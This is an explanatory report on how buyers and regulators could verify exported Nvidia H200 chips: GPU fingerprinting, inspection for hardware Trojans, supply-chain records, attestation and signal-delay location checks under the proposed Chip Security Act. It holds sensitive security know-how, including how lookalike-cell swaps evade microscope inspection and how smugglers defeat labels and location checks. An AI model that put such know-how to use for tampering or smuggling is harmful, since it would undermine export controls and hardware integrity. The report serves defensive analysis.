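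Engineers usually build a PUF into a chip as a dedicated circuit. Tee and Happel tried to get a similar effect from the ordinary circuits of an H200, using only software. Their May 2026 paper proposes using fingerprints instead of stored keys to check a chip's location.

The method uses a program that runs one thread, or stream of instructions, on each of the GPU's many parallel processing units. The threads race to read a shared counter and add one to it. Each thread records the value it read, which shows its place in the order of arrival. This order varies from chip to chip because of small physical differences. The program repeats the race many times and joins the results into a long list of numbers, which is the chip's fingerprint.

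Someone could easily copy a fixed fingerprint by recording it once and replaying it. Tee and Happel therefore start each run with a seed, a number that determines which threads take part and how long each one waits before joining the race. A different seed gives a different fingerprint on the same chip. The tester records fingerprints for many secret seeds in advance and later reveals the seeds one at a time.

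They tested the method on 24 H200s, which they rented through a cloud marketplace. They ran the program 10 times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds. To compare two fingerprints a and b, they added up the differences between corresponding numbers:

D(a, b) = Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

A smaller total means the fingerprints are more alike. For each GPU and seed, eight runs served as the registered record and the other two as the later check. The program then looked for the registered fingerprint closest to each new one. This was repeated with different choices of the eight runs, and the results were combined.

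With a single new run, the closest match was the right GPU 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). Most of the difficulty came from occasional runs that differed a lot from others on the same GPU. Using the better match from two new runs removed all the errors (confidence interval for accuracy 98.5% to 100%). In another test with 8 GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

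These are good results for a first attempt, but they don't establish that the method would work on a real shipment. At the lower end of the better interval, the error rate would be 1.5%, or about 150 mistakes in a shipment of 10,000 chips if the rate stayed the same. It might well rise, because a new fingerprint has more chances to resemble the wrong chip when the register holds 10,000 chips instead of 24.

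The experiment also did not test whether a buyer could detect a swapped chip. Every GPU in the test was already in the register, so the program only had to choose the closest match. A swapped chip would not be in the register, but it would still have a closest match. To detect it, the buyer would need a limit on how much two fingerprints from the same chip can differ, and the rates at which that limit rejects the right chip or accepts the wrong one. The paper does not report those two rates.

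The largest gap for this purpose is that Tee and Happel did not establish whether a fingerprint stays the same after transport, after the chip has been off, at different temperatures or over years of use. An H200 for China would have crossed the Pacific twice before the second measurement. New firmware might also change the timing of the race. Tee and Happel suggest taking fingerprints under several conditions or learning to correct for the changes, but leave both to future research.

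The fingerprinting method fails if an attacker can simulate a particular GPU well enough to predict its answers to new seeds. Tee and Happel can't yet prove that this is impossible, because they developed the program by trial and error, without understanding the chip's internal workings in detail. Their fallback is to develop many different fingerprinting programs, in the hope that nobody could defeat all of them.

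### A fingerprint from the factory

If the method became reliable, it could expose a swap at the American stop. Someone would fingerprint every H200 before it left the factory and store the results under its serial number. When the chips arrived, the buyer would run the same program with the same seeds and compare each chip's results with the record for its serial number, which is easier than identifying one chip among 10,000. A chip that didn't match would be a different one, or would at least need closer examination.

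The running time would be manageable. Eight runs of 2.9 seconds take about 23 seconds per chip for each seed. Testing 10,000 chips with one seed would take 64 hours one at a time, or about 8 hours on a server that tests eight at once. Mounting and unmounting the hardware would take much longer. The program also needs a working GPU in a server, so the first practical opportunity to run it would probably come after module or board assembly, not while TSMC still had the bare die.

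If the American laboratory took the first fingerprint, it could not reveal a swap made on the way to the laboratory. Nvidia could take it earlier, which would help against thieves and dishonest traders, but a buyer who suspected Nvidia would have to trust the company's own record.

China would find the fingerprints most convincing if the buyer's own engineers, or someone they trusted, took them at the factory using seeds that they chose and kept secret. Anyone who wanted to prepare a substitute's answers in advance would then have to be able to simulate the original chip. Nvidia and its manufacturers would have to agree to let those engineers in, and the January rule gives the buyer no right to demand access.

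A fingerprint could also detect a substitution that attestation would miss. Nvidia controls the certificates, so it could in theory help someone give a substitute chip the identity of the original, but it couldn't so easily reproduce the physical differences that the buyer had measured. Even a perfect match would show only that the same die had arrived. An agency could have soldered an implant to the board beside it, or the die could have contained a hidden circuit before anyone took its fingerprint.

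## Can physical inspection find a hidden change?

Physical inspection can find an extra part on a circuit board without harming the board. No published method can show that a whole H200 die is free of hidden circuits. The techniques that reveal individual transistors either destroy the chip or cover a tiny area. The inspector also needs a trustworthy design or chip to compare the images with. Imaging can't detect altered firmware.

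The main methods compare roughly as follows. A micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre, and a nanometre is a thousandth of a micrometre.

| Method | Finest detail | Reported time | Does the chip survive? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual comparison and weighing | Visible parts and markings | None published; probably minutes | Yes | Anything inside a part |
| 3D X-ray of boards and packages | 0.3 to 1 micrometre with commercial tools | Varies with area and detail | Yes | Transistors |
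| Infrared through the silicon | 1 to 2 micrometres | Several seconds per exposure | Yes | Individual logic gates |
| Power and timing measurements | No image | None published for a chip this size | Yes | Circuits much smaller than a ten-thousandth of the chip |
| Electron microscopy | A few nanometres | 23 to 53 hours for 1 to 2 mm² | No | Cells that look alike; most doping changes |
| X-ray laminography | 19 nanometres | 60 hours for a circle 40 micrometres wide | The bare die does | The smallest features |
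| X-ray ptychography of a cut-out sample | 4 nanometres | 40 hours for a sample under 5 micrometres wide | No | Everything outside the sample |

### Checks that leave the chip working

The simplest check is to compare a unit with photographs of a good one and weigh both. A scale might reveal the wrong heatsink, but an implant the size of a grain of rice probably weighs less than the normal variation between two honest modules. Markings also prove little. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, the hardware researcher Andrew "bunnie" Huang (2023) describes opening microSD cards to find out why a batch of products had failed. The cards all carried the same Kingston 2-gigabyte label, but the chips inside differed widely.

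X-rays can show parts hidden under other parts, extra solder joints, unexpected wiring and the size of a die inside a package. They are the obvious way to look for an implant like the one Monta Elkins soldered into a firewall. But ordinary X-rays pass almost straight through silicon, as Huang explains, so they reveal very little about the transistors. A malicious part that replaced a legitimate one of the same size and shape would be harder to spot than an extra part.

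Commercial 3D X-ray tools typically resolve details of 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre, according to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026). That should be fine enough to find an extra die in a package. The researchers, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, resolved details of 75 to 80 nanometres with their own laboratory instrument. Imaging about 1,200 cubic micrometres of an older chip took them just over 10 hours, compared with about 240 hours with their previous detector. However, they first ground the chip down to six circuit layers and a thin piece of silicon, which would destroy an H200.

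Infrared photography is a cheap way to see the die. Silicon becomes transparent at wavelengths of about 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres, and an ordinary digital camera with its infrared filter removed can detect some of that light. Huang shines infrared light through the back of a chip, which can stay on its circuit board, and photographs the reflection from the lowest metal layers. An earlier group got similar images with a laser tool that costs roughly a million dollars.

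Huang's sharpest pictures have about 1.13 micrometres per pixel, close to the limit for this wavelength. They show blocks of memory, the circuits that connect the chip to the outside and the texture of the logic in between, but not individual gates. The method should work on an H200, whose die sits face down, if the heatsink is removed and the back of the silicon is clean and thin enough. It could expose an older processor with false markings without relying on Nvidia's certificates. It would be far too coarse to find a small Trojan, since one pixel would cover about 125 of an H200's transistors.

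Huang suggests combining infrared images with a self-test built into the chip. A Trojan could include extra circuitry that gives the right answers during the test, but a well-designed test would force that circuitry to be large enough to show up in infrared. The idea is promising for new security chips but doesn't help much with an H200, because the designer has to build in a suitable test and the buyer has to understand it.

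A tester can also compare a chip's power draw and signal speed with those of a good chip. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) reports that these measurements typically reveal a Trojan only if it is no more than three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the whole design. Even at the better of those limits, the smallest detectable Trojan on a chip with 80 billion transistors would have 8 million transistors, while the smallest A2 Trojan needs only a few. Instruments have presumably improved since 2015, but they would need to be about a million times more sensitive to detect a Trojan that small.

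### Forty planted changes

Inspectors usually have to take a chip apart to see its individual logic gates. They remove the package, grind or etch the die and photograph it with a scanning electron microscope, which scans the surface with a beam of electrons. *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 paper by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, reports the best public test of whether this method can find a Trojan.

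The researchers examined four chips from successive manufacturing generations: 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Moos had designed the chips and had them manufactured, so the team had both the chips and their design files. Nobody could add Trojans to the finished chips, so a "red team" changed the design files instead. This produced the same kind of mismatch between chip and file as a dishonest factory would by departing from the design it was given.

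Engineers build most digital circuits from standard cells, ready-made blocks that each perform a simple operation. They fill the gaps with filler cells that do nothing. The red team made ten changes at random positions in each of the four files. Four of the ten made the chip appear to have a working cell where the design called for filler, and six made one working cell appear to have replaced another. The 40 changes affected about 0.001% of the 3.4 million cells.

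The "blue team" didn't know where the changes were. It milled and etched each chip from the back until the lowest layer was visible, then took thousands of pictures and joined them. A program lined up the combined image with the design file and compared the cells one by one.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined | 2.089 mm² | 1.848 mm² | 1.052 mm² | 0.962 mm² |
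| Changes found | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Time for the detection programs | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that a single speck of dust or a hair could hide a whole row on that chip. Debris or dust caused 161 of the false alarms across the four chips. The researchers were cautiously optimistic and expected a clean room, a better microscope and machine learning to improve the results.

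### Cells that look the same

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same pictures, is less encouraging. The red team had chosen its changes at random, but a capable attacker would choose cells that look alike. The study looked for pairs of cells that do different things but would be hard to tell apart from the back of the chip.

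They compared the cells' vias, the tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots in the pictures. To reduce the effect of dust and noise, they combined 50 examples of each type of cell where they could. They then aligned two types and calculated a similarity score:

S = m / (m + u)

Here m is the number of positions where the vias match and u is the number of vias without a match. In one example, 12 positions matched and 4 vias did not, for a score of 12/16, or 0.75. A score of 1 means the patterns are identical.

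The 28-nanometre chip had five pairs with a score of 1. The 90- and 40-nanometre chips had one each, and the closest pair on the 65-nanometre chip scored 0.97. Most of the lookalikes were opposites, such as an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, and a buffer, which passes the signal on unchanged. The five identical pairs on the 28-nanometre chip cover nine types of cell and about 9,600 individual cells. An attacker could have swapped any of these cells for its lookalike without changing the pattern of vias.

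Such a swap can do serious damage. In a 28-nanometre design for a small open-source processor, Dorschel and colleagues changed two cells, which gave every program full control of the machine. They checked the change in design files and simulations but did not manufacture the chip. Their version has no hidden trigger, so anyone who tested the processor's access controls would notice the fault. A version that stayed dormant would require changing many more cells.

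The new comparison method also found all 24 original replacements, including the three that the first team had missed. It reduced the false alarms for replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip from 343 to 91, but produced more than 5,000 false alarms on the 65-nanometre chip because it mistook bright flaws in the pictures for vias. Using both methods together would probably work best, but neither could find a swap between cells that look identical.

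The two studies differ mainly on whether better microscopes would solve the problem. Dorschel and colleagues argue that they would help with noise but not with cells whose patterns are identical, and they expect smaller process generations to be worse. They base this prediction on four chips, only one of them at 28 nanometres, and nobody has published the same analysis for the process used to make the H200. The prediction is still a good reason not to assume that sharper images would be enough.

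Designers can address this problem by excluding the nine problem cells, which leaves an attacker no lookalike to replace. In the 28-nanometre design, this added overheads of only 0.013% in area, 0.047% in timing and 0.022% in power. A buyer can't make this change to a chip that already exists.

Physical inspection can also miss changes in doping. Dorschel and colleagues note that some electron-microscope techniques can make differences in doping visible, but they expect that doing this evenly across a whole die would be expensive and difficult. Huang's statement that electron microscopes and X-rays can't detect these changes is therefore a little too strong.

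### X-ray pictures at four nanometres

X-rays can reveal all the layers of a chip without anyone having to strip them away. In 2024 a team led by Tomas Aidukas at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland imaged part of a commercial chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres. The institute's *New X-ray world record* describes the image as the sharpest of its kind. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers detail revolutionary new x-ray tech for seeing inside computer chips* identifies the chip as an AMD Ryzen processor that TSMC made with its 7-nanometre process. Of all the published experiments, this one comes closest to the technology in an H200.

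The researchers used ptychography because no X-ray lens is good enough to form such a picture directly. A beam passes through many overlapping spots on the sample, and a detector records how the X-rays scatter at each one. An algorithm then computes what structure would have produced those patterns. Repeating the process from different angles gives a 3D image.

The same group had reached about 15 nanometres in 2017 and then made little progress for years, because the beam wobbled slightly and blurred the pictures. Aidukas's team replaced each long exposure with many short ones, estimated where the beam had been in each, and combined the exposures that had the beam in the same place.

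The X-rays came from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a building. Collecting the data took 40 hours, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024), although upgrading the accelerator might in theory reduce this to about an hour. The sample was less than 5 micrometres wide, and the researchers had cut it out of the processor with an ion beam. The processor was therefore no longer intact, although people often call the technique non-destructive.

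Laminography avoids cutting the chip by tilting it flat in an X-ray beam. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *3D imaging for planar samples with zooming* describes a test in which the group mounted a full chip, scanned a large area coarsely and then scanned a circle 40 micrometres wide at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres. In *Chip Scan*, Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2020) also tried using laminography to find changes. They put a false wiring pattern into a small part of a design file, and a program detected the mismatch with the X-ray data.

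Their microscope can examine chips up to 1.2 centimetres on a side. A square die with the H200's area would be almost 2.9 centimetres on a side, so inspectors would need a larger instrument or would have to cut the die into pieces. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) wrote in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* that such methods were still too slow for large-scale inspection of chips.

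### What would the inspector compare it with?

An inspector can't tell from a picture of a circuit alone which parts are malicious. The inspector also needs a golden reference to compare it with, which is a design file or a chip known to be good. Which changes the inspector could miss depends on the reference.

A detailed enough comparison of two H200s from the same delivery would reveal a change made to only one of them, but not a change made to both in the same way. A chip that reached the buyer by another route is a better reference for detecting tampering at the American stop, because the same people are less likely to have handled both chips. It wouldn't help detect a change made at the foundry, which could be in every H200.

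To find a change made at the foundry, the inspector needs the layout that the designer sent there, which Puschner and colleagues had. Nvidia and its manufacturing partners keep that file confidential. Comparing a chip with the file wouldn't reveal a hidden function that Nvidia itself designed, because the two would match. Both Bochum studies assume that the finished design can be trusted.

An inspector with no outside reference could still compare parts of the same chip. An H200 contains many copies of the same processing unit, and a change to one copy should make it differ from the others. But an attacker could defeat this comparison by altering every copy, or by altering a circuit that appears only once, such as a security processor.

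All these comparisons are harder because manufacturers sometimes revise a die or use another supplier's part without announcing it, so two untampered boards may look different. Huang hopes hobbyists and professionals will build databases of what chips should look like. These would help people recognise ordinary revisions, although somebody would still have to decide which entries to trust.

### Can AI recover the circuit?

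An inspector who could reconstruct the whole circuit from pictures might work out what it does, and would then depend less on a reference. *SoK* (2026), a survey of two decades of research on taking chips apart, describes the steps. Engineers photograph each layer in small tiles, join the tiles and align the layers. Software then identifies the wires, vias and transistors and turns them into a netlist, which lists the components and their connections.

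AI is most useful for identifying the parts. Pictures vary so much between microscopes and chips that engineers often have to label some images by hand for every layer of every chip. *SAMSEM* (2026) describes an attempt to avoid this by adapting Meta's general image model, SAM2, to find metal wires, using pictures of 14 different chips. Accuracy matters more here than in most image recognition, because a few misread wires can spoil a netlist. Training data is also scarce, and chipmakers keep much of it secret. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) proposes generating artificial images instead.

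AI can also check a design for weaknesses before anyone manufactures it. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) used language models to examine one module of an accelerator whose source code Nvidia has published. In simulation, the module forwarded 30 of 31 test requests without checking whether the sender had permission. This is not necessarily a flaw, because the rest of the chip may do the checking. The method needs the source code, and the H200's is not public.

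AI will probably make it much quicker to interpret the pictures, perhaps soon. It may also reduce the computing needed to produce them, which can take longer than the scan. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* describes a 12.5-hour scan of a sample about 25 by 93 micrometres, for which one step of the standard reconstruction took 362 hours on eight GPUs. But software can't grind down a die or recover details that the microscope never recorded.

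### How long would an H200 take?

Nvidia says the H200 has over 80 billion transistors. Its die has the same design as the H100's, which Nvidia lists at 814 square millimetres, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA H100 Hopper GPU With 80GB HBM3 Gets Pictured*. That is nearly 850 times the area Puschner and colleagues examined on their 28-nanometre chip. At the published speeds, one instrument running day and night would take the following times to cover the whole die.

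| Method | Published scan | Time for 814 mm² at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy, lowest layer only | 0.962 mm² in 36 hours | 3.5 years |
| Laminography at 500 nanometres | 0.09 mm² in 30 hours | 31 years |
| Laminography at 19 nanometres | A circle 40 micrometres wide in 60 hours | 4,400 years |
| Ptychography at 4 nanometres | A sample 5 micrometres wide in 40 hours | 190,000 years |

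These are rough estimates, and the first is probably far too low. The H200's features are much smaller than those of a 28-nanometre chip, so the microscope would need finer pixels. If each pixel had to be a quarter as wide, the scan would need 16 times as many and take about 56 years. Pictures of the lowest layer also don't show most of the wiring above it. A well-funded laboratory could cut up the die and divide the pieces among many microscopes, but it would need a very large number of clean samples.

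False alarms would increase too. At the rate Dorschel and colleagues achieved on the 28-nanometre chip, every billion cells would produce about 62,000 false alarms, and a person or program would have to examine each one.

Faster X-ray methods could reduce the estimate. In 2020 Holler and colleagues listed improvements that might together increase the supply of useful X-rays 10,000-fold. They predicted that imaging one square millimetre at 50-nanometre resolution would then take less than 30 hours. At that rate, an H200 die would still take up to 2.8 years, and the resolution would be too coarse to show its smallest wiring. Even if ptychography at 4-nanometre resolution took only one hour per sample, imaging the whole die would take about 4,700 years.

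These figures exclude the high-bandwidth memory. Its stacks contain dozens more dies, and the inspector would need a reference for those too.

A laboratory could image only the areas where a small change would do most harm, such as the security processor or the circuits that control access to memory, destroying a few chips in the process. This seems feasible with existing equipment if the laboratory can find the right areas, though Nvidia's secrecy about the layout makes that harder. The inspection would still miss a Trojan elsewhere on the chip.

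### What can a destroyed chip say about the others?

A destructive test shows the condition of the tested chip but leaves it unusable. Whether inspectors can infer anything about the remaining chips depends on how the change was introduced.

If someone altered the masks at TSMC, every chip made with them would contain the same Trojan. Examining one chip thoroughly could then be enough, as long as the inspector had an unaltered layout to compare it with. But if someone swapped ten chips in a shipment of 10,000, the laboratory would detect the swap only if it happened to destroy one of the ten. As with the American test, a small sample would probably miss them all, and here a larger sample would destroy more of the hardware the buyer had paid for.

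Even a test that leaves the chip intact can create new doubt if the chip has to travel. Huang points out that strangers handle a chip on its way to and from a synchrotron. The buyer would know what the chip looked like at the laboratory but would have to trust the courier on the way back. This is a good argument for cheap equipment that buyers can use themselves where they install the chips.

Inspection is therefore better at finding changes made while the chips pass through the United States than changes made at the foundry. A buyer can routinely X-ray every board for added parts, and infrared images could reveal a different model of processor. A replacement H200 with a small Trojan already built into its silicon would be much harder to find.

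## Can records and location checks show where a chip has been?

Records can show where a chip is supposed to have been, and a location check can show roughly where it is when it replies. Neither can account for the whole journey from Taiwan to China. A record needs something physical to tie it to the right hardware, such as a label, a seal or a key inside the device, and people can move labels and replace seals. A location check works only when the chip is switched on and connected to a network, so it can't track a chip stored in a warehouse.

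Good records are still useful because they can narrow down who had the chance to alter a chip. A buyer has to consider this because no inspection can rule out a hidden circuit across a whole H200.

### Serial numbers, ledgers and seals

Manufacturers typically give each module, board and server a serial number and file the factory's test results under it. A buyer could ask Nvidia or the server maker when the unit with that number left the factory and whether anyone has sent it for repair. This check is one of the few cheap ways to catch a used H200 sold as new. The check works only if the number belongs to the unit, and a dishonest refurbisher could print a label with a newer unit's number.

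The electronics industry has standards for keeping such records. IPC-1782 covers how much detail manufacturers should record about each product's parts and production steps. EPCIS, from the barcode organisation GS1, is a common format for recording what moved, when, where and why. If every company that held an H200 used the same format, software could match each dispatch with a receipt and flag a crate that took four days to make a one-day trip.

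Companies can also put these entries in a shared ledger. Each entry includes a short number computed from the previous entry, so changing an old entry would create a mismatch that the other companies could see in their own copies. The ledger doesn't prevent a warehouse worker from entering a false event, or a true event for the wrong crate.

A numbered seal can show that someone opened a crate, if the buyer learns the number separately and the intruder has no matching replacement. The American stop complicates this because the laboratory must break the seal on anything it tests. For the seals to remain useful, the laboratory would have to record the old seal number, the serial numbers of the units it removed and the new seal number, then send that list to the buyer without going through the freight company. The January export rule doesn't require the laboratory to keep or send such a list.

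### Checking a server on delivery

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a guide to this problem in 2022, SP 1800-34, *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*. It relies on platform certificates, which manufacturers sign before shipping a computer. Each certificate lists the main components, with their models and serial numbers, and identifies the computer's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip on the main board that holds its own private key.

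A buyer could combine this method with attestation to check a server containing eight H200s:

1. Before opening the crate, staff compare its seal number with the one the sender supplied separately.
2. They compare the serial numbers printed on the server and its modules with the packing list.
3. They start the server away from the main network and check that its TPM holds the private key that matches the certificate.
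4. They check the server maker's signature on the certificate.
5. A program asks the components to identify themselves and compares their answers with the certificate.
6. Each GPU goes through attestation, and staff compare its identifier with the one recorded at the factory, if the seller has supplied it.
7. Staff save the results so that they can repeat the comparison after a repair.

Step 5 should reveal a different serial number if someone replaced a network card in transit. Step 3 should fail if someone swapped the whole server for another of the same model, because the other server's TPM would have a different key. But a server with an implant like the one Monta Elkins soldered into a firewall could pass every step, because the program finds only components that identify themselves, and a spy's implant is unlikely to do so.

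Many ordinary components also store their serial numbers in memory that a skilled counterfeiter can rewrite. A copied number would pass the program's check in step 5, and a valid signature on the certificate would not prevent this.

The timing of the server maker's certificate also matters. If finished servers pass through the United States, the buyer can use a certificate signed before the stop to look for parts replaced there. If only modules make the trip, a company such as Lenovo or Inspur builds the server and signs the certificate afterwards. If someone altered a module during the stop, the certificate would still list it accurately, because it records what the server maker installed, not what happened to the module earlier.

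Each kind of record has a different weak point:

| Record | What ties it to the hardware | How someone could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Packing list or invoice | A printed label | Move or copy the label |
| Seal log | The seal and its number | Fit a matching seal, or alter the goods before sealing |
| Factory test results | A serial number | Copy the number onto another unit |
| Platform certificate | The TPM's key, plus the serial numbers of other parts | Add a part that doesn't identify itself |
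| GPU identity record | A key inside the die | Alter something outside the GPU, or steal the key |
| Shared ledger | One of the above | Enter false information at the start |

Keys are the hardest of these ties to fake, but most parts of a server don't have one.

### Dummy servers and disappearing buyers

Recent smuggling cases show that labels and paperwork can prove little. In March 2026 American prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Supermicro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports. The defendants allegedly staged dummy servers at a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and attach labels, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *Pass the Chip Security Act*.

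If the allegations are true, an inspector who counted the machines and read their labels might have found everything in order. An inspector who switched the machines on and asked each GPU to sign a random number would have got no valid answers from the dummies. A distributor who can move labels to mislead American officials could also mislead a Chinese buyer this way.

The Washington Examiner describes another alleged plot, announced on 25 March, to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million. That is about $283,000 each, closer to the price of a server with eight accelerators than of a single chip. The 600 items may therefore be servers, which would mean several thousand chips.

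Some smugglers don't need to falsify anything until the chips have reached the first country that imports them. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the usual method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor legally imports the chips into a country such as Malaysia, then relabels them and ships them to China. By the time anyone asks about the chips, the shell company has often disappeared. The export records would be accurate up to the point of import, but they can't show where the chips go next. Grunewald says these shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

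A seller's own checks on its customers can fail too. In his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive said he had not believed that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, was diverting chips to China. He acknowledged that recent media reports had raised questions about the company and said Nvidia was investigating. Nobody has publicly established that Megaspeed diverted chips. At the same hearing, Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion.

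*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. That is over half the number that BIS approved for China in the six months to May 2026. Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so the true number could be quite different, but even a much lower one would mean that the existing paperwork had often failed.

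### Measuring distance with a signal

Location verification is meant to replace some of this paperwork with a measurement. GPS is unsuitable because its signals don't penetrate data centres well and are easy to fake. The main alternative is to time a message between the chip and a landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place. The landmark sends the chip a new random number to sign, as in attestation, and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive.

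Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the signal can have spent at most t/2 milliseconds going each way. The greatest possible distance in kilometres is therefore

d = 200 × t/2 = 100t

Suppose a company in Malaysia has bought some chips and the landmark is in Singapore. If a chip's reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 kilometres of the landmark. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres away, and a signal through fibre would need about 20 milliseconds to go there and back, so the chip can't be in Hainan or anywhere further north.

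A reply after 25 milliseconds would be much less informative. The chip could be up to 2,500 kilometres away, a range that includes part of southern China, or it could be in the next building on a slow connection. Real cables take detours and network equipment adds delays, so the true distance is usually well below the limit. The method can therefore show that a chip is near the landmark but not that it is far away.

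The chip's processing time adds to the uncertainty. If it takes 3 milliseconds to sign the reply, a chip 50 kilometres away would answer after at least 3.5 milliseconds, and the formula would give a limit of 350 kilometres. The operator could safely subtract the 3 milliseconds only if no attacker could produce the signature faster. Otherwise, each millisecond the attacker saved would allow the chip to be another 100 kilometres beyond the calculated limit.

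A smuggler could not fool the check by leaving an ordinary computer in Malaysia to forward the landmark's messages to a chip in China, because the messages would still take time to travel to China and back. The smuggler could succeed by extracting the chip's key and using it in a decoy in Malaysia, or by bribing whoever ran the landmark. Signals also travel about 50% faster by radio or through special hollow fibre than through ordinary fibre, so a cautious operator would use 150t instead of 100t. The 4-millisecond reply would still rule out China, but a 15-millisecond reply no longer would.

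Researchers have demonstrated the technique with Nvidia's H100. According to Transformer, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmarks, each costing about $25,000 a year, and that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. The landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The higher figure is the price of only about 420 H200s at $30,000 each. These estimates leave out the cost of investigating chips that fail to respond, which could easily be larger.

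### What this can and can't do for the H200

*The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the technique by the Center for AI Safety, an American advocacy and research group, puts the precision at about 50 miles (80 kilometres). By the formula above, the whole round trip would have to take no more than 0.8 milliseconds, which seems achievable only with a landmark close to the data centre and very little unexplained delay.

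Even 80 kilometres is too coarse for some of the most important questions about the H200. Central Shenzhen is about 30 kilometres from central Hong Kong, a difference of 0.3 milliseconds in signal delay. A signal-delay check would struggle to show whether the chips that ByteDance and Tencent received are in Hong Kong or just across the border. It would be even less useful for detecting that a licensed buyer had lent its machines to a military laboratory in the same city.

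Location checks address Washington's concern about where chips end up, but the buyer would learn almost nothing from them about tampering on the way, which is Beijing's concern. The chip is switched off while it travels, so nobody can time its replies between the factory and the American laboratory or between the laboratory and China. If someone opened the chip in a warehouse and soldered on an implant, it would still reply normally once it reached the right data centre.

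In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In his December testimony, however, Huang told senators that Nvidia had deployed it "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", though he said no company could stop smuggling alone.

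Fleet Intelligence is most useful when the customer wants to know where its own chips are, for example after a theft. A smuggler has no reason to install it. Unless Nvidia or a regulator requires every buyer to use it, a chip that doesn't report could be smuggled or could belong to a company that never signed up.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some check of this kind for exported AI chips. Representative Bill Huizenga and Senator Tom Cotton, both Republicans, introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 26 March 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment. The vote was 42 to 0, according to the bill's record on wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*.

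In June, Huizenga offered a similar text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. It covers AI chips made for data centres, including the H200, and computers that contain them. Under Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, exported chips would need a "chip security mechanism" to show whether anyone had illegally diverted them to a country such as China. The permitted mechanisms are:

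- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic confirmations that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company or another entity the Commerce Secretary trusts, if an American company keeps secure control of the chips;
- location checks through a landmark server;
- any other method that the Secretary decides can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

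Commerce could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies. The June text sets these deadlines, counted from the day the bill becomes law:

| Deadline | What the Commerce Department does |
|---|---|
| At once | Starts assessing possible mechanisms and their costs |
| 210 days | Recommends mechanisms to Congress |
| 270 days | Proposes regulations |
| 1 year | Issues final regulations and requires a mechanism for exports |
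| 2 years, then yearly for 3 more | Assesses whether stronger mechanisms are needed |
| Up to 2 years after an assessment | May require the stronger mechanisms |

The May 2025 bill would have required basic mechanisms after 180 days. In a blog post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) calculates that stronger ones might not arrive until about four years after the Act passes. She is a supporter and says she has no legal background. Some of the wording also became weaker between March and June. The March version required Commerce to make companies report chips that failed a check, but under the June version the final rule "may" include such a requirement.

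On 8 December 2026 the House published the negotiated text of the defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026), citing the South China Morning Post, names the Chip Security Act as one of three chip laws in the text. As of 9 December neither chamber had held its final vote. Negotiators may have changed the deadlines and conditions since June.

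If the bill becomes law this month and keeps the one-year deadline, the first mandatory checks would begin around December 2027. They would not cover H200s that have already reached Chinese buyers unless someone later exports or transfers them again.

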